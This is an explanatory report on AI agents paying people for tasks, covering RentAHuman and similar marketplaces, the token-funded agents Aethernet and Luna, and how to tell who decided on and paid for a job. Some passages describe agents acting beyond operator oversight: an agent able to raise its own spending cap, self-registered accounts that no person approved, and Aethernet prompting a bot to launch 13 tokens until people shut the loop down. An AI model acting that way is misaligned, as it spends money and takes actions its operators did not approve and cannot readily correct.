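# AI agents that pay people for physical tasks: marketplaces and crypto bounties, 2024–2026

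## What it takes to show that an AI agent hired a person

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that takes actions through software tools, such as searching the web, filling in a form, sending a payment or posting a job. It has no body, so a person usually has to do physical tasks such as standing on a street corner or carrying a parcel. Since late 2024 a few agents have offered people money for various kinds of work, and since February 2026 online marketplaces have let agents advertise physical jobs much as a person would. The best known is RentAHuman, created by the crypto software engineer Alexander Liteplo. Workers list their skills, location and hourly rate. Whoever posts a job, called the requester, offers a bounty, which is a stated sum for a stated task.

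In the first days of February 2026, an agent named "Symbient" posted one of the site's earliest bounties, offering $100 to someone who would stand in a crowded spot with a sign reading "An AI paid me to hold this sign". *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*, an article on the technology news site The Decoder, reproduced the listing. It reported that the platform pays people after the work is done, in stablecoins, which are crypto tokens meant to keep the value of a currency, usually the US dollar. The article didn't name the person or company behind Symbient or anyone who took the job, and its author suspected that the whole platform was a gimmick.

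Whether an AI hired a person here depends on who decided on the job, whose money the $100 was, whether anyone held up the sign, and whether that person was then paid. Some of these conditions can be met without the others. An agent's operator (the person or company that sets it up, gives it goals and can switch it off) may have thought up the stunt and typed it in. Someone may have stood in the crowd for an hour without being paid. Or the agent may have had the idea, and the operator may have made the payment manually.

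A later job shows why a worker's sign is not evidence of who hired them. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026), an article in the Spanish newspaper El País, included a photograph of a RentAHuman worker in downtown Budapest with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job". But a human artist, Peter Weiler, had posted the job, which paid $70, according to iProfesional's *La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas* (2026). The wording of the sign was part of the order.

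A matching sign also does not show that someone took Symbient's offer. Daily Friend (2026), a South African opinion site, retells a WIRED story in which an agent hired a man in Toronto to hold a sign with the words Symbient had asked for. That may have been a different job. Futurism's *Liberation Day* observed that sign-holding soon became the standard errand on RentAHuman, whose front page included a Tokyo resident at Shibuya Crossing among its examples. When many people hold nearly the same sign, the wording alone cannot connect a photograph to a particular listing.

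### Who decided: four levels of initiation

"An AI hired me" can describe anything from a person filling in a web form to a program acting on its own plan. Four initiation levels separate these cases by who made the decision. The right-hand column shows how Symbient's listing could hypothetically have come about at each level.

| Level | Who decides | How the Symbient listing could have come about |
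|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person writes and posts the job | Someone registers as "Symbient", writes the advertisement and posts it |
| 2 | A person tells an agent to post a particular job | The operator types "offer $100 for someone to hold this sign", and the agent posts it |
| 3 | An agent decides to hire while pursuing a goal a person set | The operator asks for publicity, and the agent settles on a paid sign-holder |
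| 4 | An agent chooses the goal as well | The operator supplies money and no task; the agent decides to seek publicity, then to hire |

All four routes lead to an identically worded advertisement, so the text of a listing is poor evidence of its origin, even when it sounds machine-written.

RentAHuman allows different degrees of agent involvement. According to Dallas Innovates' *'RentAHuman' Platform Includes North Texans Who Can Be Rented by AI Agents*, a user can browse and message workers personally, or connect an agent that searches, posts and manages the hiring on its own. Users can also share the hiring with an agent. On RentAHuman's home page, *Hire humans for any task*, the requester can describe the task and then either choose someone nearby or let an agent make the match. An agent that picks the worker for a job its operator dictated has done some of the hiring, but the job is still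 at level 2 because the operator decided to have it done.

For most claims, the important distinction is between deciding to hire and carrying out an order to hire. Semafor reported that an agent helping to run a convention noticed that supplies were low and paid a person to deliver beer, which is a good candidate for a real decision. If that account is complete, the case belongs at level 3, because people set the goal of running the convention and the agent worked out that this required more beer and a person to deliver it. If an organiser had sent the agent a message saying "get someone to bring more beer", the case would belong at level 2, although the delivery would have looked the same to people at the bar.

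Level 4 is harder to establish, since somebody always writes an agent's first instructions and a broad instruction is still a goal. First-person language is weak evidence. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, a study of RentAHuman's public bounties, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) describe an account named "Bubo Dangerson" that offered $90 for the design of a robot shell and wrote "I need a body." They judge the detailed specifications and the account's rapid posting consistent with autonomous authorship. An agent may have composed the text, but the wish for a body could have come from the operator, because a language model writes in whatever character its instructions give it.

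The lower levels are also likely to be the most common. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a commentary by a lawyer who joined the site as a worker, notes that an agent there usually works for the company or developer that connected it. *Les IA peuvent déjà louer des humains*, from the French technology site Clubic, says that there is always a client behind the AI, either a private person or a business, who has given it an assignment. iProfesional reports that Liteplo himself has said people usually post the jobs. So a claim that an agent decided to hire someone needs more evidence than the job's appearance on a site for agents.

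### Whose money it was

With crypto wallets, who controls the money is a separate question from who decided to hire. A wallet is software that manages an address on a blockchain, a public ledger of transactions shared by many computers. Each address has a private key, a long secret number, and anyone who holds the key can sign a transfer out of the address. The network checks that the signature is valid but cannot check whether a program or a person produced it.

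A payment from an agent's wallet does not show that the agent decided anything, because an operator who sets up the wallet can keep a copy of the key and use it to withdraw money or sign payments in the agent's place. This is possible at any initiation level. At level 1, a person might write the job and pay for it from an address known as "the agent's wallet". An agent at level 4 might choose its own goal and worker but still have to wait for the operator to approve the transfer.

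The operator may not be the source of the funds either. A token-funded agent gets its money from a crypto token, digital collectibles or donations tied to it, so the buyers and donors ultimately pay the worker. Marketplaces usually use escrow, in which the platform holds the requester's money until the work passes inspection and then releases it to the worker. According to Clubic, RentAHuman's terms make the client responsible for the agent's actions and require the client to pay anyone the agent recruits on the client's behalf. The client therefore owes the money even if the agent made every decision.

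### The evidence, and how much of it outsiders see

The best evidence of who decided to hire the person is the agent's timestamped log of the instructions it received, the text the model produced at each step and the calls it made to outside tools. For Symbient, the log would show whether the idea of a paid sign-holder first appeared in something the operator wrote or in the model's output. Operators hold these logs and rarely have to show them to anyone. Since "an AI hired a human" is good publicity, a published extract is weaker evidence than a full log that someone independent of the operator can check against the records of the marketplace or the model's provider.

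Outsiders can sometimes see how a job reached the site. A poster can use the website or one of two programmatic channels, an API or MCP (the Model Context Protocol). An API is an interface through which one program sends requests to another. MCP is a standard way to connect a language model to outside tools, so that an agent can search profiles, post a job or start a payment without custom code for each service. Mehta and Deshkumar downloaded 303 public bounties on 20 February 2026 and found that a prefix in the poster's identifier showed which channel the poster had used. Of those bounties, 99 had come through the API or MCP.

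Mehta and Deshkumar rightly caution against reading that as 99 jobs from agents acting alone. The channel is evidence that software sent the posting, but it doesn't show who wanted the job done. A person can send a posting with an API key and no language model, and an agent on an MCP connection may have a person approving its steps. Some agent postings can also go uncounted, since a program that operates a web browser looks like an ordinary visitor.

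RentAHuman also has a field for the type of requester, but users or the platform assign these labels and nobody verifies them, so they cannot establish who designed or supervised a task. In the February data, 300 of the 303 bounties were labeled "human", including all 99 from the programmatic channels. Labels for agents and bots had become more common by the end of May, when YeckehZaare (2026) took a second snapshot of the market for *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*.

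The transaction record is the evidence that a worker was paid. The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks* reported that in early February workers had to connect a crypto wallet to receive payment in stablecoins or through Ethereum, a large public blockchain. A direct payment leaves a public entry with the amount, the time and the two addresses, and anyone who knows the agent's address can trace which addresses funded it. The entry carries no names, so someone still has to connect each address to its owner. Clubic found that by September Rent-a-Human's documentation described workers withdrawing their earnings through Stripe Connect, a conventional payment service whose records are private, which made payments harder for outsiders to check.

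A photograph or video with its time and place, a dated delivery receipt, or a witness with no stake in the matter would settle whether the job got done. Passers-by can see a sign in a busy square, but such public work is unusual. For a parcel or a crate of beer, the proof normally stays with the requester. The status on the public listing is not a reliable substitute for such proof. A bounty can have spots for several workers, and in the February data 35 of the 37 bounties with the status "completed" had no spots filled. Mehta and Deshkumar point out that requesters can close a bounty manually whether or not they hired anyone.

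Showing that a worker was paid requires both a record of the transfer and the worker's confirmation. The fields YeckehZaare could collect from public listings include price, status and the number of applications, but none of them is a record of payment. Proof that the work was done isn't enough either, because workers can finish a task and not be paid. A researcher who worked on the February study applied for a bounty that asked people to follow an Instagram page, followed it and sent in a screenshot, but the requester never accepted the application or paid.

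Workers are the easiest witnesses for a reporter to find, and they can describe the work and the payment with some authority, but they are poorly placed to say who hired them. A worker on RentAHuman sees a display name and a set of instructions, and may have no contact with anyone before being paid. Most "an AI hired me" stories rely on a worker and a photograph, which are good evidence about the errand but very little evidence about the decision behind it. The Decoder's article on Symbient's offer has even less evidence, with only a name, a price and a request.

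### Timeline, 2024–2026

The first were Luna and Aethernet, token-funded agents that began offering people payment in late 2024. RentAHuman followed in February 2026 and within days claimed more than 81,000 workers and around 80 active agents, The News International reported. Its rivals include Human Pages, GoHireHumans and Humwork. YeckehZaare found the first two nearly empty in May and again in August. Humwork, a start-up backed by Y Combinator, lets agents consult human experts over MCP. By late 2026 RentAHuman advertised more than 787,000 profiles and was selling sign campaigns on busy corners to any paying customer, though El País in October called its success "symbolic for now".

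## Token-funded agents that paid people, 2024–2025

In the autumn of 2024, more than a year before RentAHuman opened, two agents were offering people money on social media. Aethernet, usually shortened to Aether, was on Farcaster, a social network that links accounts to crypto wallets. Luna was an animated pop idol that streamed on TikTok and posted on X. Both depended on fans who bought tokens or collectibles connected with them. They paid mostly for drawings, writing and publicity, and Luna's best-known job was a mural.

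### From a token sale to a payment

A fan's money passes through five steps on its way to a worker, and the operator can intervene in the first four.

| Step | What happens | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Sale | Fans buy a token, a collectible or a subscription | Choose what to sell and on what terms |
| Funding | Money or tokens reach the agent's wallet | Top up the wallet or empty it, with a copy of the key |
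| Decision | A program sends the model a message, and the model's reply contains a payment order | Write the instructions, choose what the model reads, replace the model |
| Transfer | Another program turns the order into a transaction and signs it | Set limits, demand approval, block the order, or send a payment the model never ordered |
| Receipt | The tokens arrive at the worker's address | Normally nothing, since the sender cannot reverse a completed transfer |

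An agent can raise money fairly directly by selling digital collectibles. To "mint" a collectible is to create a new copy of a digital work, with a blockchain entry as proof of ownership. The buyer pays for the copy, and part of the price can go straight to the seller's wallet. Aethernet's developer, who goes by Martin, has described the plan as a loop in which the agent earns ether (Ethereum's own currency), buys the token of Martin's community, commissions work with it, mints the work and earns more ether.

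Virtuals Protocol, the platform behind Luna, issues 1 billion tokens for each new agent, according to the crypto research firm Four Pillars. These tokens trade against the platform's own token, and holders can vote on the agent's development. The platform is also designed to use the agent's revenue to buy back and destroy its tokens, which should make the remaining ones more valuable. When Four Pillars wrote about it, this revenue system was not yet running and most users had come to speculate.

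A token's market value is a poor guide to what its agent can spend, because when one speculator sells the token to another, the money goes to the seller rather than the agent's wallet. In When Shift Happens' podcast interview with the agent Luna, *I interviewed Luna* (2025), the host said its token, LUNA, had recently been worth more than $100 million in total, while the agent put its own net worth at around $1.2 million.

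An agent that holds its own token can also pay people before it has received any money. The worker then has to find a buyer for the tokens, so the worker's pay comes from that buyer.

A language model produces text only when another program gives it an input, such as a fan's message or a signal from a timer. If that text contains a correctly formatted payment order, a payment program can act on it. The agent Aethernet posted its payment orders publicly. The Farcaster user ting described an incident involving Aethernet in *Sorry, I set off the AI agents*, and in the comments the agent offered ting 100 HIGHER, the token of Martin's community. When ting accepted, Aethernet posted a line that tagged the payment program Paybot and gave ting's name and the sum, though anyone logged in to Aethernet's account could have typed it.

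Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* explains why outsiders cannot rule out interference by an agent's developer. A developer who has seen an account's credentials can copy or remember them, so nobody can verify a promise to leave the agent alone. Followers also cannot tell whether the developer has changed how the agent behaves.

One remedy is to run the agent in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. If the software creates the wallet's key there and never releases it, the operator can't sign payments in the agent's place. Four Pillars mentions an open-source project, TEE_HEE, that works this way, but says the field still needed verification and does not say that Luna had it. The operator would still write the agent's initial instructions, so sealing the agent would not show who first thought of hiring someone.

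### Aethernet and its bounties

Liquid Culture, a podcast about crypto and culture, gives the developer's full name as Martin Antequil. He co-founded Higher, which is a brand, a token and an online community. The token, HIGHER, was trading months before the agent existed, and the newsletter writer Kaloh says in *AI Agents Take Over and Pump.Fun on Base* that the agent was meant to boost and expand it. Paying people in HIGHER served that purpose regardless of what they produced, because each payment gave the token another holder and often led to a public thank-you.

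*Farcaster*, an article on the crypto news site Bankless and the main public source on Aethernet's finances, put the agent's treasury near $150,000. The money came from community donations, sales of collectibles, and subscriptions through Hypersub. Collectors had minted one of its works more than 466,000 times and another 348,000 times. Even if the whole treasury had come from those two works, that would be about 18 cents a mint, so the typical purchase was probably tiny. Kaloh reported that the wallet had passed $100,000 within days of the agent's launch.

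By then Aethernet had issued 59 bounties on Bountycaster, a bounty board built on Farcaster. They were worth a little over $1,600 in total, which is about $27 per bounty and roughly 1% of the treasury. Typical bounties were commissions for art from the Higher community. These figures count offers, and Bankless does not report how many were accepted or paid.

*AI Art Patron Commissions Special Edition BizarreBeasts Comic* is an artist's account of accepting a commission from Aethernet. The artist, who illustrates the comic BizarreBeasts by hand, had been talking with Aethernet on Farcaster about why the comics appeared on a blockchain and not through traditional outlets. Aethernet then proposed a special edition for the Higher community and offered to pay in HIGHER through Bountycaster. The artist drew a green beast named Hans letting go of balloons with the Higher logo and released the result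 as a free collectible, which people minted nearly 300 times in three days. The artist reports being "paid in crypto" but doesn't say how much.

Several other payments were closer to tips, since nobody had hired the recipients. The 100 HIGHER for ting was thanks for an article ting had already written. Kaloh got about $5 as a gift and mentioned it in a newsletter with around 17,000 readers. In *Creating Poetry With Aether*, MKKStacks rearranged Aethernet's posts into poems for a community contest, and the agent ordered a payment of 200 HIGHER after reading them.

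None of this work was an errand. The comic may have involved pen and paper, but the artist delivered it online. The nearest thing to a physical job is a collectible called "i exist in stone", which the agent described in its sales pitch as "the first physical manifestation of ai consciousness". If someone carved a stone for it, that was physical work, but in describing the collectible Kaloh doesn't identify a maker or mention a fee.

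### How much Martin controlled

The best evidence that Aethernet acted without Martin's approval is the incident that ting wrote up. On 8 November 2024 a Farcaster user asked Aethernet to think up a token and tag Clanker, a program that launches tokens on request, to create it. A few hours later ting reposted an exchange between the two programs, and the repost set them replying to each other more than a hundred times. In about half an hour Clanker launched 13 tokens at Aethernet's prompting. People had to shut Clanker down to end the loop, and Martin learned about it afterwards.

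So Martin was not checking every post. The incident is weak evidence that the agent had plans of its own, since two programs that reply to each other's posts can continue indefinitely without having any. It also involved no payment to a person, and Martin may well have controlled the agent's money more tightly than its posts.

The podcast episode *Building Autonomous Ethereum Agents with Aether and $HIGHER Creator Martin* (2024) calls Aethernet "semi-autonomous". According to the episode's description, followers could get a response by mentioning the agent, and it "learned" to create and pay bounties with help from people it talked to. In a later note, ting explained that Aethernet ran on a model from the AI company Anthropic that kept no memory of earlier conversations and relied on background information from Martin. A user could have explained Bountycaster to it within one thread, but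 for the skill to last beyond that thread, someone presumably had to add it to the agent's instructions or background material, which Martin supplied.

The BizarreBeasts commission is the best candidate for level 3 on the initiation scale, where an agent decides to hire while pursuing a goal that a person set. Martin had given Aethernet the job of promoting Higher, and by the artist's account the proposal for a comic came up in conversation. But the artist could see only the agent's posts, so the commission is at level 3 only if Martin didn't suggest it privately. The other 58 bounties could be at level 2 or level 3, depending on whether a follower told Aethernet to post them or the agent decided to itself.

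### One commission, from offer to wallet

The comic shows how far an outsider can trace a payment. Under Bountycaster's rules from November 2024, a poster tags the service's bot in a public message stating the task, the amount and, optionally, a deadline. Language-processing software then reads the message and lists the bounty.

Bountycaster let an account post bounties if it predated Farcaster's opening to the general public or had a "power badge". Anyone else had to ask a member of staff for a review. Under the rules at the end of October, Bountycaster would also list a bounty of up to $250 if two badge holders liked the message. A new account such as Aethernet's therefore needed a badge or help from people before it could offer work there.

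Once the comic was ready, the artist would have replied in the thread with proof, and the poster would have marked the bounty complete, which only the poster can do. Bountycaster holds no money in escrow. The two sides arrange payment themselves, and the service shows the poster the worker's most recent verified wallet address. They are also expected to settle their own disputes.

The artist's article gives no sum, wallet address or transaction identifier for the comic payment, so the evidence that the money arrived is the artist's word. That is decent evidence, since the artist stood to lose if Aethernet did not pay, but outsiders cannot look up the payment.

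Aethernet ordered a tip of 200 HIGHER for MKKStacks in the comments under the poems, and MKKStacks thanked it. Paybot then replied to Aethernet, "press send to confirm your transaction", so the tokens had not moved when MKKStacks said thank you. MKKStacks asked Martin whether he approved these payments for the agent, then asked Aethernet to confirm. The comments contain no reply to either and no sign that the transfer went through.

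Paybot's message has two possible explanations. Aethernet's software may have been able to confirm a transaction by itself, in which case the delay was a technical problem. Or Martin may have sent each payment himself at the agent's request. MKKStacks evidently thought the second was possible. In either case, the agent's public order to pay someone is weak evidence that the person was paid.

The artist did not publish a transaction identifier. With one, anyone could have looked up the transaction on Base, the low-fee blockchain built on Ethereum where Aethernet kept its treasury. A transfer of the bounty amount from Aethernet's known address to the artist's, soon after the comic came out, would have left little doubt that the agent's wallet had paid for the comic.

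The entry would still not show whether Martin or the agent's software had signed the transfer. It would not normally give a reason for the payment either, so 200 HIGHER paid for a poem would look the same as 200 HIGHER paid for a favor. An observer has to infer the reason from the bounty post.

The ledger also cannot show that two addresses belong to different people. An operator could open a second Farcaster account and have the agent award it a bounty. The ledger would correctly record the amount and time, even though the operator had paid themselves. Checking where each address first got its funds, and whether the tokens later returned to the sender, can expose a careless operator. A careful one would leave no such link, so finding none does not prove that the two parties are independent. A recipient's history outside the transaction is better evidence. The BizarreBeasts artist, for example,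 was already publishing the comic.

### Luna's tips, mural and pizza

Luna began as a livestreaming character and got control of an X account on 21 October 2024, according to Solana Compass, a crypto information site. It sent its first tips five days later. Four Pillars describes one campaign in which Luna sent LUNA tokens to users who had put a Base wallet address in their X profile. This required only a text edit, which advertised Base, the blockchain Luna used.

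The mural is the better example of hiring, but it may have been a contest. When asked on When Shift Happens for an example of employing humans, Luna said it had commissioned a mural artist and paid $500. ChainCatcher, a crypto news site, describes a graffiti challenge with a $500 prize from Luna's wallet, and Solana Compass calls it a doodle challenge. Luna's remark that it enjoyed "the different interpretations of my persona" also suggests there were several entries. If it was a contest, "hired" overstates the arrangement, because entrants do the work first and most get nothing.

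The descriptions also disagree about how physical the work was, since a mural is painted on a wall but a doodle can be drawn on a tablet. None of the three accounts names the artist or gives the location of a wall. The interview and ChainCatcher give the prize as $500 but don't identify the token, so outsiders have no recipient or token amount to search for on the ledger.

ChainCatcher says Luna organized the challenge autonomously. In the interview, the agent rated its autonomy eight out of ten, acknowledged some scripted elements, and said it could not yet start a task without a prompt from a person or a "trigger event". A language model's description of its own workings is not reliable. Even with this limitation, an agent that a timer starts every hour might still decide for itself to hold a contest.

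Luna, apparently unlike Aethernet, also had a public website with a running record of the model's reasoning. This record could in principle show whether the idea of a mural first appeared in the model's output. But the operator ran the site and chose what went on it, and neither the interview nor ChainCatcher's account quotes the relevant entry.

People at Virtuals also had good reasons to think of the contest before Luna did. The company had a team of 12 working on Luna, including marketers, and they planned to promote the agent's wallet activity to crypto audiences in the last quarter of 2024. A contest paid from the wallet fits that plan very well. Luna's instructions are not available, so the more cautious rating for the mural is level 2, where a person tells the agent to run a particular job. The case for level 3 rests on descriptions of Luna as autonomous, which come from the agent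 itself and from crypto publications. The wallet-address campaign also looks like level 2, since Virtuals introduced it together with the feature that let Luna send tokens.

According to a report on CryptoRank, Luna also arranged for a pizza to be sent to Jesse Pollak, a developer of the Base blockchain, after an exchange with him on X. Luna passed the request to another agent, Byte, which placed the $30 order and paid through Coinbase's merchant payment service. The payment led to physical work, since people had to make and deliver the pizza, but the restaurant would have handled the order the same way if Pollak had placed it himself. Pollak had publicly supported Luna's use of Base, so he was not a neutral witness.

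### Was Luna first?

Luna's reputation as the first AI to hire people for crypto rests mainly on the mural. The host of When Shift Happens told Luna, "You're the first AI agent to ever employ humans." But Aethernet also has a strong claim to be first, based on the dates. A podcast episode about Aethernet came out on 7 November 2024, and according to its description, the agent created and paid bounties in HIGHER in the first couple of weeks after its launch. Aethernet was therefore offering paid work by early November at the latest.

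Luna's first tips, on 26 October, may predate Aethernet's first bounty. But those tips went to people who had engaged with Luna's posts, and if tipping counts as hiring, Aethernet's early tips count too. The art challenge came after 26 October, according to Solana Compass, which gives no exact date, and no later than the interview of 15 January 2025. Luna would have been first only if the challenge fell in the short gap before Aethernet's first bounty, and none of these accounts place it there.

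Bountycaster's lists of accepted tokens are weak evidence for the same conclusion. The 29 October list included HIGHER but not LUNA, although Luna could run a contest on X without using Bountycaster.

Luna may still have been the first agent to pay for physical work if the winning entry was painted on a wall, since Aethernet's known commissions were digital. Confirming this would require finding the wall and the painter.

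### What the payments were worth

Both tokens lost nearly all their value, so workers' real pay depended on how quickly they sold. HIGHER traded at about half a cent in September 2024, before Aethernet's launch, according to CoinMarketCap. It peaked at 6.4 cents on 15 November, during a boom in AI-themed tokens. By February 2025 it had fallen to 0.84 cents on Coinbase, and in late November 2026 it traded at about a hundredth of a cent, according to CoinMarketCap. The table applies those prices to the two payments that Aethernet ordered publicly.

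| Payment order | At the peak, November 2024 | February 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 HIGHER to ting | $6.40 | $0.84 | $0.01 |
| 200 HIGHER to MKKStacks | $12.79 | $1.68 | $0.02 |

The order for ting dates from around the peak, so it was probably worth a few dollars at the time. The same decline applies to the bounties. If Aethernet had paid out the full $1,600 in HIGHER at the September 2024 price and the recipients had kept all of it, their tokens would have been worth about $35 in total in November 2026. At the peak price, $1,600 would have bought far fewer tokens, which would have been worth $3 by then.

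LUNA peaked at about 25 cents. In August 2026, CoinGecko's *Luna by Virtuals* listed it at 98.9% below that peak, with less than $700 traded in a day. If the mural artist received the $500 in LUNA at the peak price and never sold, the prize would have been worth $5.50 by then. If the artist received it at the 6 to 9 cents that ChainCatcher quoted, it would have been worth $15 to $23. An artist who took stablecoins, or sold the LUNA on the day, would still have had $500.

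## How a job runs on a marketplace built for agents

Aethernet and Luna offered work mainly to people who already followed them. RentAHuman gives any agent a searchable directory of strangers, a place to advertise jobs to them and an escrow service. Its founders, Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani, met at the University of British Columbia and opened the site on 1 February 2026. It took a day and a half to build, according to *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are 'Meatworkers'* (Becher, 2026), an article on the technology careers site Built In. Becher calls the site "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI model wrote most of the software from plain-language descriptions. The start-up accelerator Y Combinator then accepted the company into its spring 2026 batch.

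RentAHuman changed its procedure several times during the year. The table follows the fullest account, the guide to version 1.12.0 of its MCP software, which Pkg Stats' *rentahuman-mcp* reproduced at the end of May 2026.

| Step | What an agent can do alone | Where a person comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Register with a name and an email address, and receive an API key | An operator can link the agent to their own account, but doesn't have to |
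| Search | Read profiles and reviews | Nowhere |
| Offer | Post a public bounty, send messages or start a direct hire | On a standard account, the operator pays for a direct hire at a checkout page |
| Selection | Accept or reject applicants | Workers decide whether to apply |
| Proof | Review what the worker sends | The worker does the job and documents it |
| Payment | Release the escrow or dispute the work | RentAHuman's staff decide disputes |

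So by the end of May, paying was the only step at which an ordinary direct hire called for the operator.

### Getting access

A person can post a job by logging in to the website and filling in a form. An agent needs an API key, a secret code that identifies an account to the platform. The process for getting a key has changed.

The original procedure for getting a key is in a "skill", a file of instructions that an agent reads to learn how to use a service. In the first version, *rentahuman.ai*, Liteplo told users to sign up, subscribe to verification for $9.99 a month and create a key in their account settings. A version that appears to be later, on Open Skill Index's *Skills rentahuman*, recommends a pairing code instead. The agent requests a short code, the operator types it into the website, and the agent's software saves the key automatically. By the end of May an agent could also register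 itself and get a key immediately, without an operator.

With a pairing code, someone has to deliberately give the agent access. Self-registration removes that step, so an agent account may exist that nobody specifically approved. A person can also run the registration command and name the account "MyBot", so self-registration doesn't prove that an agent created the account. Self-registered accounts may have fewer powers. The software has a command that shows whether an account is paired or verified and what it can do, and an account must be verified before it can create more keys.

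Each installation also generates a private and a public cryptographic key and derives the agent's identifier from the public one. This stops strangers from posting under the agent's identifier, but the operator still can, because the private key is in a file on the computer where the software runs. A user can also create any number of named identities, so several apparently separate agents may have one owner.

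Operators can restrict what an agent does after it connects. Sazabi's *RentAHuman*, a setup page for another company's agent, describes a read-only switch and separate switches for individual tools. With the payment tools off, the agent can look for a photographer but cannot pay one. Outsiders do not see these settings, so they cannot tell from a listing whether the agent behind it could complete the hire.

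### Making an offer

An agent can search for free without a key, filter people by skill, city, country, name and hourly rate, and retrieve up to 200 profiles at a time. Mehta and Deshkumar found in February that the profiles also include identity-verification badges and crypto wallet addresses.

The agent can then advertise the job to everyone or approach one person. To post a public bounty, it must provide a title, a description and a price, and choose between a fixed fee and an hourly rate. A bounty can have 1 to 500 spots, and the price is per worker. The guide gives the example of a bounty for 10 people to hold signs in Times Square for two hours at $75 each, which would cost $750 if all ten were paid.

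To hire someone directly, the agent can message them, agree on terms and create a "personal bounty" for them. It can also create the bounty and assign the worker with a single command, without messaging first, or book a time slot for a service the worker has advertised. Workers get emails about new messages at most once every four hours, so the agent may wait a while for a reply.

RentAHuman also has a simpler booking system, separate from bounties. API Evangelist's *Rentahuman Bookings API*, part of an independent catalogue of software interfaces, lists commands for booking a person and updating the booking. According to the guide, a direct booking made with a valid key starts as "confirmed", with no pending stage, and can go straight to "completed". Becher reports that workers can choose whether to accept a request, but a booking's initial status does not record that choice, so "confirmed"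 is not evidence that the worker agreed to come.

### Choosing workers

When someone applies for a public bounty, RentAHuman can notify the agent's software with a webhook, an automatic message from one server to another. The webhook can prompt the model to act, so the agent can read and accept the application while its operator is asleep. The agent can also accept several people for one bounty. The platform automatically rejects the remaining applicants only when every spot is full.

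Every response that RentAHuman's servers send to an agent includes a "next_steps" field, which gives the exact command to use next. Once an operator has dictated the job, a model can complete a hire competently by following these prompts, without planning much itself.

Some photo, video and document bounties have no selection stage. Workers upload their files without applying first, and the requester reviews the files. Workers therefore do the job before anyone has agreed to hire them, much as in Luna's art contest.

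### Putting up the money

On a standard account, an agent that starts a direct hire receives a link to a Stripe payment page. Under the guide's intended procedure, the operator opens the link and pays, and the money goes into escrow. An agent that could control a web browser and had card details might be able to complete the page itself. Enterprise customers pay only after confirming that the work is complete.

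Only direct hires come with a promise of "guaranteed payment". The guide mentions no deposit for posting a public bounty, so an advertised price is weak evidence that the requester has set the money aside. This applies to the early sign-holding offers, which were public listings.

By July, operators could also authorise spending in advance. API Evangelist's *Rentahuman*, a profile of the company's software, reports that requesters could fund escrow by card or in USDC, a dollar stablecoin. API Evangelist's *Rentahuman Wallet API* describes spending alerts, spending caps and automatic top-ups, with amounts of up to $100,000. If the wallet balance pays for jobs, as these controls imply, the operator can approve a budget once and let the agent spend it.

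An API command changes the wallet controls, so an agent could raise its own cap if its key has permission to use that command.

### Proof and release

The worker does the job and sends evidence, typically a photograph with a timestamp or location data. Becher describes an agent that reviews the photograph and automatically triggers payment after accepting it. A person can also review the evidence on the website.

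Payment can also go ahead without a review. For a personal bounty, the escrow goes to the worker two days after the deadline if the requester does nothing. In one of the guide's examples, the deadline for a set of product photographs is 1 April and the photographer receives the $200 on 3 April. The automatic payment protects workers from requesters who disappear, including agents whose operators have switched them off, but a completed payment is therefore not evidence that an agent inspected and accepted the work.

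On RentAHuman, a requester who is unhappy with the work can open a dispute, and an agent can submit it. The dispute freezes the money until a human administrator at the platform reviews the case and decides the outcome.

### Payout routes, fees and checks

RentAHuman soon added more ways to pay workers. In early February workers had to connect a crypto wallet. By 11 March, when Becher's article came out, RentAHuman was paying through crypto, Stripe or platform credits. Credits are the weakest evidence of payment of the three, because they are only a balance RentAHuman owes until the worker can withdraw or spend them. In July the lawyer who signed up for JURIST found that the payment page used ordinary card and bank transfers, and by September the documentation described withdrawals through Stripe Connect.

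The platform's software still gave agents the crypto wallet addresses on workers' profiles at the end of May, and USDC was still an option for funding escrow in July. An agent with its own wallet could also send money directly to those addresses, but the worker would not have the protection of escrow.

Most bounties were priced in dollars, even when crypto was the main way to pay. Of the 303 bounties that Mehta and Deshkumar collected in February, 278 were priced in US dollars, 12 in euros and 13 in crypto, including three in USDC. Most workers therefore knew roughly what a job was worth, unlike someone who accepted a token such as HIGHER or LUNA, whose price could change.

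Conventional payments exclude some workers. A JURIST writer registered from Iran, and the site told him that bounties were not available in his country. He argues that banks and automated compliance checks often refuse more people than sanctions law requires, and that those people often have few other ways to earn foreign income. Crypto payouts could in principle reach some of them, but not on a platform that blocks their whole country.

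RentAHuman takes a cut of each completed bounty, though Becher does not give the percentage. Becher reports that workers could list themselves for free, a verified account cost $9.99 a month, and requesters paid no flat fee. This last point probably applied only to people using the website, since Liteplo's first skill file required the same subscription for an API key.

Subscriptions brought in money early. In his profile on Y Combinator's *RentAHuman*, Liteplo claims $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue within two weeks. Recurring revenue normally excludes one-off commissions, so if the figure is right and all of it came from verification subscriptions, about 2,000 people were subscribing. The company could earn subscription fees whether or not anyone completed a job.

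By December the home page advised requesters to check a person's verification before choosing them. During the period when verification cost money, a missing badge may have meant only that the worker didn't want to pay for one. Agents needed only a name and an email address to register.

### How rival marketplaces divide the work

Human Pages lets an agent do more of the hiring without its operator. ClawKit's *humanpages*, a directory entry for the service, says agents pay workers directly in USDC and the platform charges no fee. According to Socket, which publishes information on software packages, an agent can register itself and start immediately, with a limit of 15 jobs a day. It can earn an optional trust badge by posting on social media or sending a payment. An agent with money in its wallet could therefore find, hire and pay someone without a person approving any step. The payment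 would appear on a public blockchain. But if the money goes directly between wallets, the worker is at a disadvantage because nobody holds it while they do the job.

On OpenTrain AI, by contrast, an agent's request to hire someone and fund the escrow stays pending until a signed-in person confirms it, according to the platform's *Human Approvals (Co-Sign)*. A job there can still be at level 3 on the initiation scale, because the agent may have had the idea. But a person always knows about the hire before any money moves, and their approval leaves a record that an investigator could request.

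Several other services require the money earlier than RentAHuman does for a public bounty. KlawWork locks the payment when an agent creates a job and charges the agent 5% if the job is completed. On renthuman.ru, which Glama lists in its directory of MCP tools, the operator tops up a balance in USDT, another dollar stablecoin. The agent can then post tasks, choose workers and approve payments from that balance. ReverseCentaur, described in Glama's *reversecentaur-mcp*, combines escrow with a minimum rate of pay. Its server enforces the minimum, so an agent can't offer less even if its operator tells it to.

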